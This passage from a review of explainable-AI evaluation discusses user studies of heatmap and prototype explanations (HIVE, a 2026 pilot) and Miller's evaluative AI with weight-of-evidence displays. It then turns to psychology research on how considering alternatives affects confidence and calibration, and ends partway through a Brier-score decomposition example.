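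An easier test replaces the runner-up with unrelated classes. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two explanations fitted a picture better, one built from the model's highest-scoring classes and the other from random classes. Rudin's example suggested a similar check with an absurd class. Participants did better than chance on everyday images, so they could tell at least some of the explanations apart, but a random class is much easier to reject than a close rival.

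### Choosing among four unnamed explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, made the task harder by adding candidates and hiding their names. In their four-option task, people saw a photograph of a bird and explanations for four possible species, labelled only by position, and had to pick the explanation for the true species. The true species was always among the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

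The study covered Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence for each class from small regions of the picture and predicts the class with the highest total, so its heatmaps show the actual calculation. ProtoPNet compares regions of the picture with prototypes for each species, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk for each test. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also asked participants which of the four classes the model had predicted. These are the results on birds:

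| Method | Picked true class, model right | Picked true class, model wrong | Guessed model's answer, model right | Guessed model's answer, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The BagNet results are the clearest sign that people have trouble telling the maps apart. BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly coloured map, so people could identify its prediction just by picking the reddest of four maps. They did so about half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for BagNet's top classes look similar to the human eye.

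ProtoTree scored low for a different reason. Its full tree has 511 decision points, so participants were shown most of the model's path and made only the last two decisions, which led to one of four species. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so they understood how such trees work. But their judgements of whether a patch resembled a part of the bird barely correlated with the model's (0.06).

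Grad-CAM users were good at identifying the correct species when the model was right, but did no better than chance when it was wrong. Even then, more than half of their guesses about which species the model had predicted were correct, so they could often tell its answer without recognising the error.

This is expected because an explanation shows the model's evidence, which favours the wrong class when the model is wrong. Someone who read the maps perfectly and always chose the best-supported species would score 100% when the model was right and 0% when it was wrong. To catch an error, people also need enough knowledge of their own to notice that the evidence is bad, for instance because the map highlights a branch. The task was designed to exclude such knowledge.

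The differences between methods are harder to interpret because each method explained a different network. The networks may have made different mistakes and had different runner-up species, so Grad-CAM's lead could be partly due to easier sets of candidates.

### Judging one explanation at a time

Kim and colleagues also gave people a single explanation of the model's prediction and asked whether the prediction was correct. This is close to what users do with a single-class display, although the class in this task was again unnamed.

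| Method | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

People accepted most predictions, right or wrong, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Struski and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their own explanations of bird classifications, and participants accepted 81% of right predictions and 57% of wrong ones.

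Grad-CAM had the best score in the four-option task when the model was right, but here it barely helped people separate right predictions from wrong ones. A single Grad-CAM map usually covers some part of the bird, which looks reasonable. People may notice its weaknesses only when they compare it with the maps for other species.

The four-option task removes the temptation to agree with the model, because people aren't shown which option it chose. When the model was wrong, Grad-CAM users rejected its prediction 32.8% of the time in the single-explanation task and found the true species 26.4% of the time in the four-option task. These results don't show that seeing four explanations makes people better at catching errors. The two percentages measure different things, since a person can reject the model's answer and then pick another wrong one. Kim and colleagues don't report how often people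 in the four-option task avoided the model's mistake.

### A smaller repeat in 2026

In November 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both tasks for a pilot study with 33 people. They compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that explain their answers part by part. Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part of the bird separately. ProtoViT matches parts of the picture with prototypes, and PDiscoFormer divides the bird into regions and colours each region by how strongly it supports the class.

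Every participant used all four methods but saw only three examples of each per task, which gave 99 answers per method and task. The model was wrong in about half of the examples. The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right predictions people accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected. Guessing would give 50% in that column and 25% in the first three.

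| Method | True class, all examples | True class, model right | True class, model wrong | One explanation, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 30.0% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 32.0% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% | 50.8% |

IsoPartFormer came first in the four-option task, but only its lead over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Its lead over Grad-CAM was three answers out of 99. When people judged one prediction at a time, Grad-CAM came first, about 10 points ahead of ProtoViT, and IsoPartFormer scored close to chance.

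In both studies, the best method for choosing among four classes wasn't the best for judging one prediction, but Grad-CAM's position is reversed between the two. Its balanced accuracy in HIVE works out at 52.6%, behind BagNet and ProtoPNet. Its four-option score when the model was right was 71.2% in HIVE and 49.0% in the pilot (95% interval 36% to 62%). The studies used different networks, photographs and participants, and the results evidently depend on such details, so a developer couldn't safely use either ranking to choose a method.

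Tomczyk and colleagues also report how often people's choices in the pilot matched the model's prediction, whether or not it was right: 51.5% for IsoPartFormer, 46.5% for ProtoViT, 38.4% for Grad-CAM and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer. Combined with the table, these figures show what people chose when the model was wrong. For IsoPartFormer, 51 of the 99 choices matched the model, and the model was right in 28 of those. So in 23 of the 50 examples the model got wrong, people picked the same wrong species as the model. They picked the true species in only 15. With Grad-CAM, people picked the model's wrong species in 14 of 50 examples and the true one in 16.

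These numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in HIVE. The explanations that best conveyed the model's choice also led people to repeat its mistakes most often.

### What hiding the names changes

Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people couldn't answer from general knowledge. If a photograph shows a dog and the options are "dog", "chair", "lamp" and "kettle", people can answer without an explanation. Using bird species reduces this problem because most people can't name them, and hiding the names removes the rest. It also means the scores can only be compared with guessing, because without names or explanations people would have nothing to choose between.

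In a separate version with everyday images, Kim and colleagues displayed the photograph's true label, because many such pictures contain several objects and participants might not know which one counted. The four options still had no names. Accuracy in picking the true class changed only slightly:

| Method and case | Without true label | With true label |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, model right | 51.2% | 49.2% |
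| Grad-CAM, model wrong | 30.0% | 27.2% |
| BagNet, model right | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| BagNet, model wrong | 26.0% | 27.2% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led people to prefer maps that neatly covered the named object. But with 50 people per test and large differences between participants, drops of two to four points could easily be due to chance.

Knowing the true label didn't help people. It almost reduces the task to matching one name to one of four maps, such as finding the map for "violin". With Grad-CAM, people succeeded about half the time when the model was right and barely more often than chance when it was wrong. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that people can't reliably match ordinary maps to names, even though nobody had selected these images for being easy to confuse.

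Hiding the candidates' names also makes an explanation much less meaningful. A highlighted handle is good evidence for "screwdriver" but not for "syringe", so a user who doesn't know which class a heatmap is for can't judge it and has to rely on how it looks. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between participants' choices and three standard measures of how well a heatmap covers the object, and it remains unclear what participants relied on instead.

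Users would normally see the class names. A birdwatcher who reads "Laysan albatross" can recall that the species has a white throat and check whether the map highlights it. Names could make explanations more useful than these tests suggest, or less useful, because a user who recognises the right name may ignore the maps. Neither bird study separates these effects. Separating them would require comparing names alone, explanations alone, and both together.

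Participants can still take a shortcut when the names are hidden. Explanations from IsoPartFormer and ProtoViT include photographs of other birds, which the model compares with the new one. A participant who sees four such explanations can ignore the highlighted parts and choose the bird that looks most like the one in the picture. Grad-CAM explanations don't include photographs of other birds. This shortcut may be one reason why IsoPartFormer and ProtoViT did better in the four-option task than in the single-explanation task, where there is only one bird to compare and it usually looks similar enough. Tomczyk and colleagues didn't test this, but it could be tested by showing people the reference photographs without the highlighting.

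*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) raises a different objection to HIVE. Many prototype models weigh all their prototypes together, and how strongly each one matches affects the decision. HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the strength of the matches, so participants see a process that differs from the model's. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in early trials found the originals overwhelming. The low scores for prototypes may therefore be due as much to the simplified display as to the method.

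Both tasks also force people to choose, so a confident judgement and a blind guess can produce the same answer. *DisParQ* (2026) handles this better in a related test of visual concepts, in which 120 participants saw examples of one concept and chose which of four regions in a new picture matched it, or "none of the above". A similar option in the four-option task would show how often people find none of the explanations convincing, which matters when the model's evidence is poor for every candidate.

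The pilot's share of errors is also unrealistically high. IsoPartFormer classifies more than 90% of bird photographs correctly, but about half of the predictions in the pilot were wrong. Testing many errors is sensible for studying how people react to them, but the overall scores then don't predict performance in ordinary use. If the model were right 90% of the time, people who chose as they did in the pilot would find the true species in about 54% of cases, compared with 90% for someone who always accepted the model's answer.

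## Showing evidence for every class without a recommendation

In the four-option task, people were never told which class the model had chosen, because that would have spoiled the test. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes hiding the model's choice from real users too. In this approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each option, and the user decides.

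Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and tells you what counts for and against it, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The survey measured what people like, which may not be what helps them. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people placed more trust in the kind of explanation that led to worse decisions.

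Miller mainly argues that people who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it. An explanation then gives them reasons to accept it, and even a contrastive explanation offers only evidence for the recommended class and against the others. When the model is wrong, users need evidence against its answer and for another one. Miller therefore wants systems to present evidence for and against every option, however low its predicted probability, and to let users compare any two.

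The proposal draws on research showing that experts tend to narrow a problem down to a few options by intuition and then examine these one at a time. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

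Miller sketches a screen that lists seven possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin lesion, with three highlighted as plausible. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

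Another objection is that a recommendation can itself make people think again. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), medical staff made better decisions with recommendations and a summary of the relevant information than with no AI support, but the summary alone didn't significantly improve their diagnoses. One suggested reason is that a conflicting recommendation challenges a person's first idea, whereas someone given only information can look for facts that support it. The summaries weren't organised as evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the study is only indirect evidence against Miller's design.

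### Weight of evidence

To put the proposal into practice, a system needs a number for how strongly each feature supports each class. Several of the systems tested so far use the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a feature $x$ is if hypothesis $h$ is true with how likely it is if $h$ is false:

$$\text{woe}(h : x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here a hypothesis is a candidate class. A positive weight counts for the class, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the feature makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, the weight is also how much the feature changes the log odds of $h$.

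With three classes, "not $h$" covers the other two, and a feature's probability under "not $h$" is its average across them, weighted by their prior probabilities. For example, a house could be in a low, medium or high price band, all equally likely at first. If 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 30% of medium-priced and 10% of high-priced ones, the average for medium and high is 20%, so the weight of "old" for the low band is $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$, using natural logarithms. The table adds a second invented feature, "well built", treated as independent of "old" within each band.

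| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of houses that are old | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight of "old" | +1.10 | −0.15 | −1.50 |
| Share of houses that are well built | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weight of "well built" | −1.50 | +0.29 | +0.69 |
| Weight of both together | −0.35 | +0.78 | −0.59 |
| Probability given both | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Medium is the most likely price band, although neither feature is strong evidence for it. The house's age makes a high price unlikely and its quality makes a low price unlikely, which leaves medium. A user who looked for the longest positive bar would choose low. Adding the separate weights for medium also understates the combined evidence for it, giving 0.13 instead of 0.78. The weights add up correctly only if the weight for "well built" is calculated among houses already known to be old, which raises it from 0.29 to 0.93 for medium. The sizes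 of the bars then depend on which feature is considered first.

Weight of evidence is contrastive in the same way as the weighted contrast described earlier. If all classes were equally likely beforehand, the class with the greatest total weight is always the predicted class, so a careful reader can still work out the model's recommendation.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applies the same measure to images, with a tool for the seven skin diagnoses in Miller's example. The tool finds visual concepts in a photograph, such as irregular pigmentation, and gives each one's weight for whichever diagnosis the user selects. With eight automatically discovered concepts, it classified 140 test images about as accurately as the original networks. Le and colleagues tested only this accuracy, not whether the evidence helps anyone make a diagnosis.

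### Sorting houses into three price bands

Le and colleagues' house-price study is the most direct test of showing people evidence for several classes. They recruited 302 people online to judge the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house: construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and air conditioning. They then divided 100 points among low, medium and high price bands according to how likely they thought each one was.

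The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three displays. One group saw the model's recommendation and a bar chart of the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same kind of chart for the predicted class but was not told which class it was. The third group got no recommendation but could use a menu to view a labelled chart for each of the three price bands.

| Measure | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation only | Evidence for all classes |
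|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Compared with showing a recommendation and its explanation, showing evidence for all classes greatly reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance by a smaller amount. The model was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six. On average, participants who saw evidence for all classes made 1.2 fewer mistakes on the houses the model got wrong and 0.4 more on those it got right. Their Brier scores were better by a small but statistically significant amount (p = 0.016), and completion times hardly differed.

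The explanation-only group over-relied on the model almost as much as the all-class group did, so hiding the recommendation may account for the whole reduction in over-reliance. The additional evidence seems to have helped when the model was right, because under-reliance was 17 points lower than with the unlabelled chart. But the two displays differ in labelling as well as in the number of classes, and a chart with no label is hard to use at all. Le and colleagues also had no group that saw a recommendation together with evidence for all classes, so their results can't show what a multi-class display adds for someone who already knows the model's answer.

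Miller expected users to feel more in control without a recommendation. But participants who saw evidence for every class and no recommendation didn't report feeling significantly more in control than those who were given one, or trusting the system more. Each participant used only one display, so none of them could compare the displays.

### What people wrote about their decisions

Le and colleagues gave the same task to another 95 people and asked them to explain each answer in writing. People shown evidence for every class mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did on 10 of the 12 houses. Those who saw an unlabelled chart mostly ignored it and reasoned from the features of the house. People given a recommendation often used the features to check it, and one rejected it because it didn't seem to account for the house's age.

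The written answers also show that people noticed close calls. For one house, the charts for low and medium both showed substantial evidence for and against, and a participant wrote that "both medium or low could be viable". Some people then chose the band with slightly better evidence, while others went back to the features. Recognising such uncertainty was the expected benefit of the screwdriver and syringe heatmaps, and people did so here without seeing any probabilities.

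The same display could also mislead them. For another house, every feature counted in favour of medium, and there was strong evidence against high. All the participants who saw these charts chose medium, but the house was in the high band. Hiding the recommendation did not prevent this mistake, because the evidence pointed to the same wrong answer.

The training may have encouraged this. In one practice question, all the evidence supported medium, and the answer told participants they could therefore be confident in choosing it. The instructions warned that the evidence could be wrong, but that doesn't help people recognise when it is.

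Le and colleagues leave the problem of misleading evidence to future work. In the position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest representing evidence as formal arguments that users can contest, and having several models debate the options. A second model could expose the first one's mistakes, provided it doesn't make the same ones. Whether users would benefit remains open.

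### How the result depends on the model's accuracy

Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on exactly half of them. This gives equal room to both kinds of mistake, but it also favours any display that makes people follow the model less. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If the model is right with probability $q$, and $O$ and $U$ are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, a person's accuracy is

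$$q(1-U) + (1-q)(1-O)$$

Evidence for all classes lowered $O$ by 20.6 percentage points and raised $U$ by 6.6. The gain and the loss cancel out when $6.6q = 20.6(1-q)$, at $q = 0.76$. If the rates in the experiment held elsewhere, the advantage in accuracy would disappear once the model is right about 76% of the time.

| Model is right | Accuracy if people always followed it | With recommendation and explanation | With evidence for all classes |
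|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 76% | 76% | 69% | 69% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 73% |

At the break-even point, both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every prediction. That person would start to do better than the all-class group at a lower model accuracy, about 66%.

The calculation assumes that everyone who rejects the model's wrong answer chooses the right one. This holds if Le and colleagues used their formula, which counts every wrong answer on a house the model got wrong as over-reliance. If they counted only people who agreed with the model, some of those who disagreed will have chosen the other wrong band. If only half of those who disagreed chose the right band, the advantage would disappear at about 61% instead of 76%.

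It also assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the model is, and that the kinds of error stay the same. People might learn to follow a reliable model more closely, with either display. Le and colleagues chose three of the six errors from cases in which the model was very certain, but real models probably make a smaller share of their mistakes with such certainty. If evidence for all classes is most useful when the model is uncertain, its advantage could therefore last beyond 76%.

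### An income estimate with two classes

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the approach independently and found no benefit. The 375 participants in Germany each saw four people described by 20 characteristics, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person's income was above the median. The model was a logistic regression, and a method called SHAP divided its output among the characteristics. Bar charts and short texts showed which characteristics raised the probability and which lowered it.

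Of the five groups of participants, the on-demand group matched Miller's proposal most closely, because its members got no recommendation and had to click to see the evidence for or against a high income.

| Group | People | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 |
| All evidence shown, no recommendation | 64 | 0.185 |
| No assistance | 62 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 |
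| Evidence on demand, no recommendation | 91 | 0.230 |

For comparison, the model alone scored 0.178, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154 after correcting for multiple tests), but the on-demand group had the worst mean score.

That doesn't prove the displays work equally well. The gap between the best and worst means is about three times its standard error, which would usually be notable, but it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. The overall test also compares ranks, so a few very poor scores affect its result much less than they affect a mean. The on-demand group's scores varied the most, which suggests that a minority of participants did very badly. Each person gave only four estimates, so one confident mistake is enough to make a score very poor.

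The two groups without a recommendation had access to the same evidence, but the group that saw it immediately had the better mean. If that difference is real, it is probably because the on-demand group had to ask for the evidence, and more than a third of them didn't open all of it. Miller presents control over what to examine as one of the main advantages of his proposal, and this result would weaken that argument.

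When participants described how they had decided, those without assistance mentioned about three characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the on-demand group and at most two in the other groups. Kornowicz suspects that assisted participants relied on the system for some of their thinking. They may also have mentioned fewer because they could also write about the system's output.

### Why the two studies disagree

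The studies differ in so many respects that neither one refutes the other.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate classes | 3 | 2 |
| Features per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model right | 50% | 75% |
| Evidence visible at first | One price band, others from a menu | None in the on-demand group |
| Format of the evidence | Bar charts | Bar charts and text |
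| Bonus | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on the Brier score |

The most important detail for multi-class displays is that the task had only two classes. Evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one, so the participants in effect saw one explanation split into two lists. They couldn't discover a third option they had overlooked, or see that two of several classes were close while the rest were implausible.

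Accuracy alone could explain the disagreement. Kornowicz's model was right on 15 of the 20 people in the sample (75%), which is almost exactly the break-even point in the calculation above. At that accuracy, the rates from the house-price study imply that evidence would have an advantage of only 0.2 percentage points over a recommendation. Even if Kornowicz's participants had reacted to the displays exactly as Le and colleagues' did, an experiment of this size would almost certainly not have detected the difference. This comparison is rough because it applies rates from a three-class task to a two-class task and uses the share of right answers, not the Brier score.

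Evidence is also harder to weigh with 20 features than with six. Kornowicz had added the texts because people in a pretest didn't understand the bar charts well. The default display could have influenced the results in the other direction. Le and colleagues showed the evidence for the low band first, and Kornowicz points out that this may have anchored people to that band.

The incentives rewarded different things. Le and colleagues paid their bonus for at least nine right answers out of 12, so participants only had to give the right band the most points and earned nothing extra for reporting honest probabilities. Nine was also hard to reach because the model was wrong on six houses. In the income study, every estimate affected the bonus, and participants did best by stating their true beliefs. The larger payments were meant to imitate the stakes of the important decisions for which Miller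 designed the approach, though a few pounds can do that only to a limited extent.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) also uses three classes, but in a task where evidence accumulates over time. In its example, a car could be going to a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. A right turn counts against the park (−0.33) and equally for the other two destinations (+0.22 each). After the car passes the turn-off for the petrol station, the totals are +0.64 for the supermarket and −0.11 for the petrol station. For each destination, the system shows only the moment with the highest total, as support, and the moment with the largest drop, as counterevidence.

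In their experiment, 275 people watched for illegal activity at sea. They decided which of three destinations a vessel was heading for and whether to send the coast guard. One group saw the evidence for and against each destination. The other two groups saw the model's prediction with an explanation, one with probabilities and one without. The model was right in half of the six scenarios, as in the house-price study.

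For the destinations, the evidence group relied less on the model when it was wrong but erred more often when it was right. Measured by Brier score, showing evidence did better than showing a prediction without probabilities in three scenarios and worse in three. It did significantly better than a prediction with probabilities in only one scenario and worse in none. Simply stating how sure the model is may therefore provide much of the benefit.

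Alshehri and colleagues conclude that evidence helps in complex scenarios, because two of the three scenarios where it did worse were simple. But the model was right in three scenarios and wrong in three, so the even split in results could also reflect whether the model's advice was good. For the coast guard decision, the evidence group scored better than both other groups in one scenario, and the results for reliance were inconclusive.

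In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested a combination missing from the house-price study, a recommendation with a way to explore alternatives. They asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no assistance, and the other four had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these four could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The other three got a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with the option to explore other interpretations.

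The Brier scores did not differ significantly, so Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people needed before they answered yes. They calculated this threshold from the hit rate $H$, the share of real themes people accepted, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share of false themes they accepted:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

$Z$ converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A threshold of 0 is neutral, and a higher threshold means people are more reluctant to say yes. Compared with no assistance, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34, and a recommendation with alternatives by 0.21. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. The chance to explore alternatives therefore did little to offset the effect of the recommendation.

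Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias, but the recommendations moved people towards neutral from a very cautious starting point of 1.16. Whether that is harmful depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A lower threshold for saying yes is worrying if a false yes means accusing an innocent person, but welcome if a false no means missing a disease. They also compared each group with the unassisted one and found effects of 0.09 and 0.19, both with standard errors of 0.06, so it is uncertain whether people who explored the evidence differed from those who only got a recommendation.

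Miller co-authored every experiment described here that favours the approach, and the one independent test found no benefit. No experiment so far has varied the model's accuracy and the number of classes separately, which would be necessary to settle the disagreement.

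## How seeing alternatives affects confidence and calibration

A display can change how sure people are without changing what they answer. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed psychology experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or just imagined it, and then became more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they weigh the evidence and what further information they look for, at the expense of other possibilities.

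A heatmap shown only for "screwdriver" encourages users to look for how the picture supports that answer. Being given this explanation may raise their confidence much as writing one would.

### Explaining a second outcome

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether explaining another outcome undoes the effect of explaining the first. In the third experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division during the 1993 season. Most of them then wrote reasons why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and some then did the same for a second team. Finally, everyone estimated the Expos' chance of winning and rated their confidence in their predictions about the team from 0 to 13.

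| Teams explained | Expos' estimated chance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 8.06 |
| Expos | 68.6% | 9.53 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% | 7.76 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% | 7.98 |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45.1% | 7.45 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.5% | 9.24 |

Explaining why the Expos might win raised their estimated chance by 23 percentage points. Explaining a second team's chances as well removed most or all of that increase, unless the second team was the Florida Marlins, who were in their first season and whom nearly everyone expected to finish last. If the same holds for classifiers, adding the runner-up to a display should reduce a user's confidence, but adding a very implausible class should have little effect. Showing evidence for every option, however improbable, as Miller proposes, would then reduce confidence no more than showing it for the few plausible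 ones.

The second explanation also made people think of teams they hadn't explained. Those who explained the Cardinals or the Cubs moved the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time, from about third place to second on average. They didn't rank the team they had explained any higher than other participants did. A heatmap for the runner-up class might likewise remind a user of a class that isn't on the screen, though nobody seems to have designed a display with that in mind.

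Hirt and Markman call these judgements "debiased" because they match those of people who explained nothing, but that doesn't make them accurate. An estimate of 46% for the Expos was probably too high to begin with. People who explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they gave the Phillies at least as good a chance, the two teams would account for more than 90%, leaving less than 10% for five other teams, four of which they considered reasonable contenders.

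An earlier experiment in the same paper measured people's confidence in their own judgement separately from their belief in an outcome. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students the records of two firefighters, which showed no relationship between taking risks and doing the job well. Students who explained why risk-takers might be better firefighters estimated a correlation of 0.65, those who explained the opposite estimated −0.17, and those who explained nothing estimated 0.32. Students who explained two different relationships gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, regardless of which two they explained or in what order, but they were as confident in their estimates as everyone else. A multi-class display could similarly make users doubt the recommended class but leave them just as sure of their final answer, which is the confidence that calibration depends on.

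Considering more alternatives doesn't always reduce bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. They asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event might have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who had to list ten found it difficult and became more biased, presumably because the difficulty suggested to them that the event could have turned out differently in only a few ways.

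### Naming the alternatives

Confidence can also fall simply because someone lists the alternatives by name. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support $s$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A is its share of the total:

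$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(\text{alternatives})}$$

The important assumption is that a description gains support when it spells out what it includes. Suppose a user looking at the photograph of the screwdriver compares "screwdriver", with a support of 6, with "something else", with a support of 2. The judged probability of a screwdriver is 6/8, or 75%. If the screen instead lists "syringe", "pen" and "anything else", these might have supports of 2, 1 and 1. The alternatives now total 4, so the probability of a screwdriver falls to 60%, even though the photograph is the same.

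Breaking the hypothesis that people are judging into its components, by contrast, makes it seem more likely. In a related model by the psychologists Brenner and Koehler, each component makes its own contribution to the hypothesis's total support. A display that breaks "bowed instrument" down into "cello" and "violin" could therefore make users more confident that the object is a bowed instrument but less confident that it is a cello.

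According to the theory, when there are only two outcomes, as in Kornowicz's income study, people's probabilities for them add up to 100%, so naming the other outcome should make no difference. In the house-price study by Le and colleagues, participants in every group divided 100 points among the same three named price bands, so any difference in confidence between the groups must be due to the recommendation or the evidence, not to the list of names.

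The effect can be larger for image classifiers with hundreds of classes. Tversky and Koehler also found that when people judge several possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%, especially if the evidence is compatible with all of them. Nearly identical heatmaps are compatible with every class they are shown for, so a user who rates each class separately could end up 70% sure that the object is a screwdriver and 60% sure that it is a syringe.

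Lower confidence improves calibration only if people were overconfident before. People often are overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which answers that people called absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time. But a list of alternatives lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so a user who was right to be 90% sure would become underconfident.

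### Reading alternatives instead of thinking of them

The baseball fans had to write down reasons for a second team's victory, so they had to find out whether they could make a believable case. A multi-class display gives users both the hypotheses and the evidence, and they can glance at the heatmap for a runner-up without asking whether it makes a believable case for that class. Hirt and Markman mention a 1994 study by Koehler that suggests this difference matters. People who came up with their own hypotheses before making a prediction considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated hypotheses that the researcher had specified.

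Experiments by Sieck (2007) are closer to a display of explanations for several classes, because participants were given the options with the question. Confidence and overconfidence both fell when people evaluated each option independently. Sieck's explanation is that people otherwise fixate on one option. However, these participants had to evaluate the options, whereas a display only lets people do so. In Benk and Miller's experiment, letting people explore alternatives made little difference.

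The warning from Sanna and colleagues may not apply to displays, because it depends on the effort of thinking up alternatives, which the system supplies here. Showing ten heatmaps could still backfire if eight of them highlight nothing convincing, because a user might conclude that no other class fits and become surer of the recommendation. The alternatives would then have the same effect as explaining the Marlins, which left people almost as confident in the Expos as if they had explained no other team. This would be easy to test by varying how many implausible classes appear next to the runner-up.

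### What a Brier score combines

Lower confidence is useful mainly if it falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. Koriat (2012) distinguishes two ways in which confidence can correspond to performance. One is calibration, and the other is resolution, or discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score combines both with a third quantity, accuracy. If a person states confidence $c_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ answers and gets a share $a_k$ of those right, and $a$ is the share of all answers that are right, then

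$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{accuracy term}}$$

Four invented readers show how the parts work.

| Reader | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% | Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
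| Ben | 70% | Always 95% | 0.063 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Cora | 70% | 90% on half, 50% on half | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| Dev | 80% | Always 95% | 0.023 | 0 | 0.183 |

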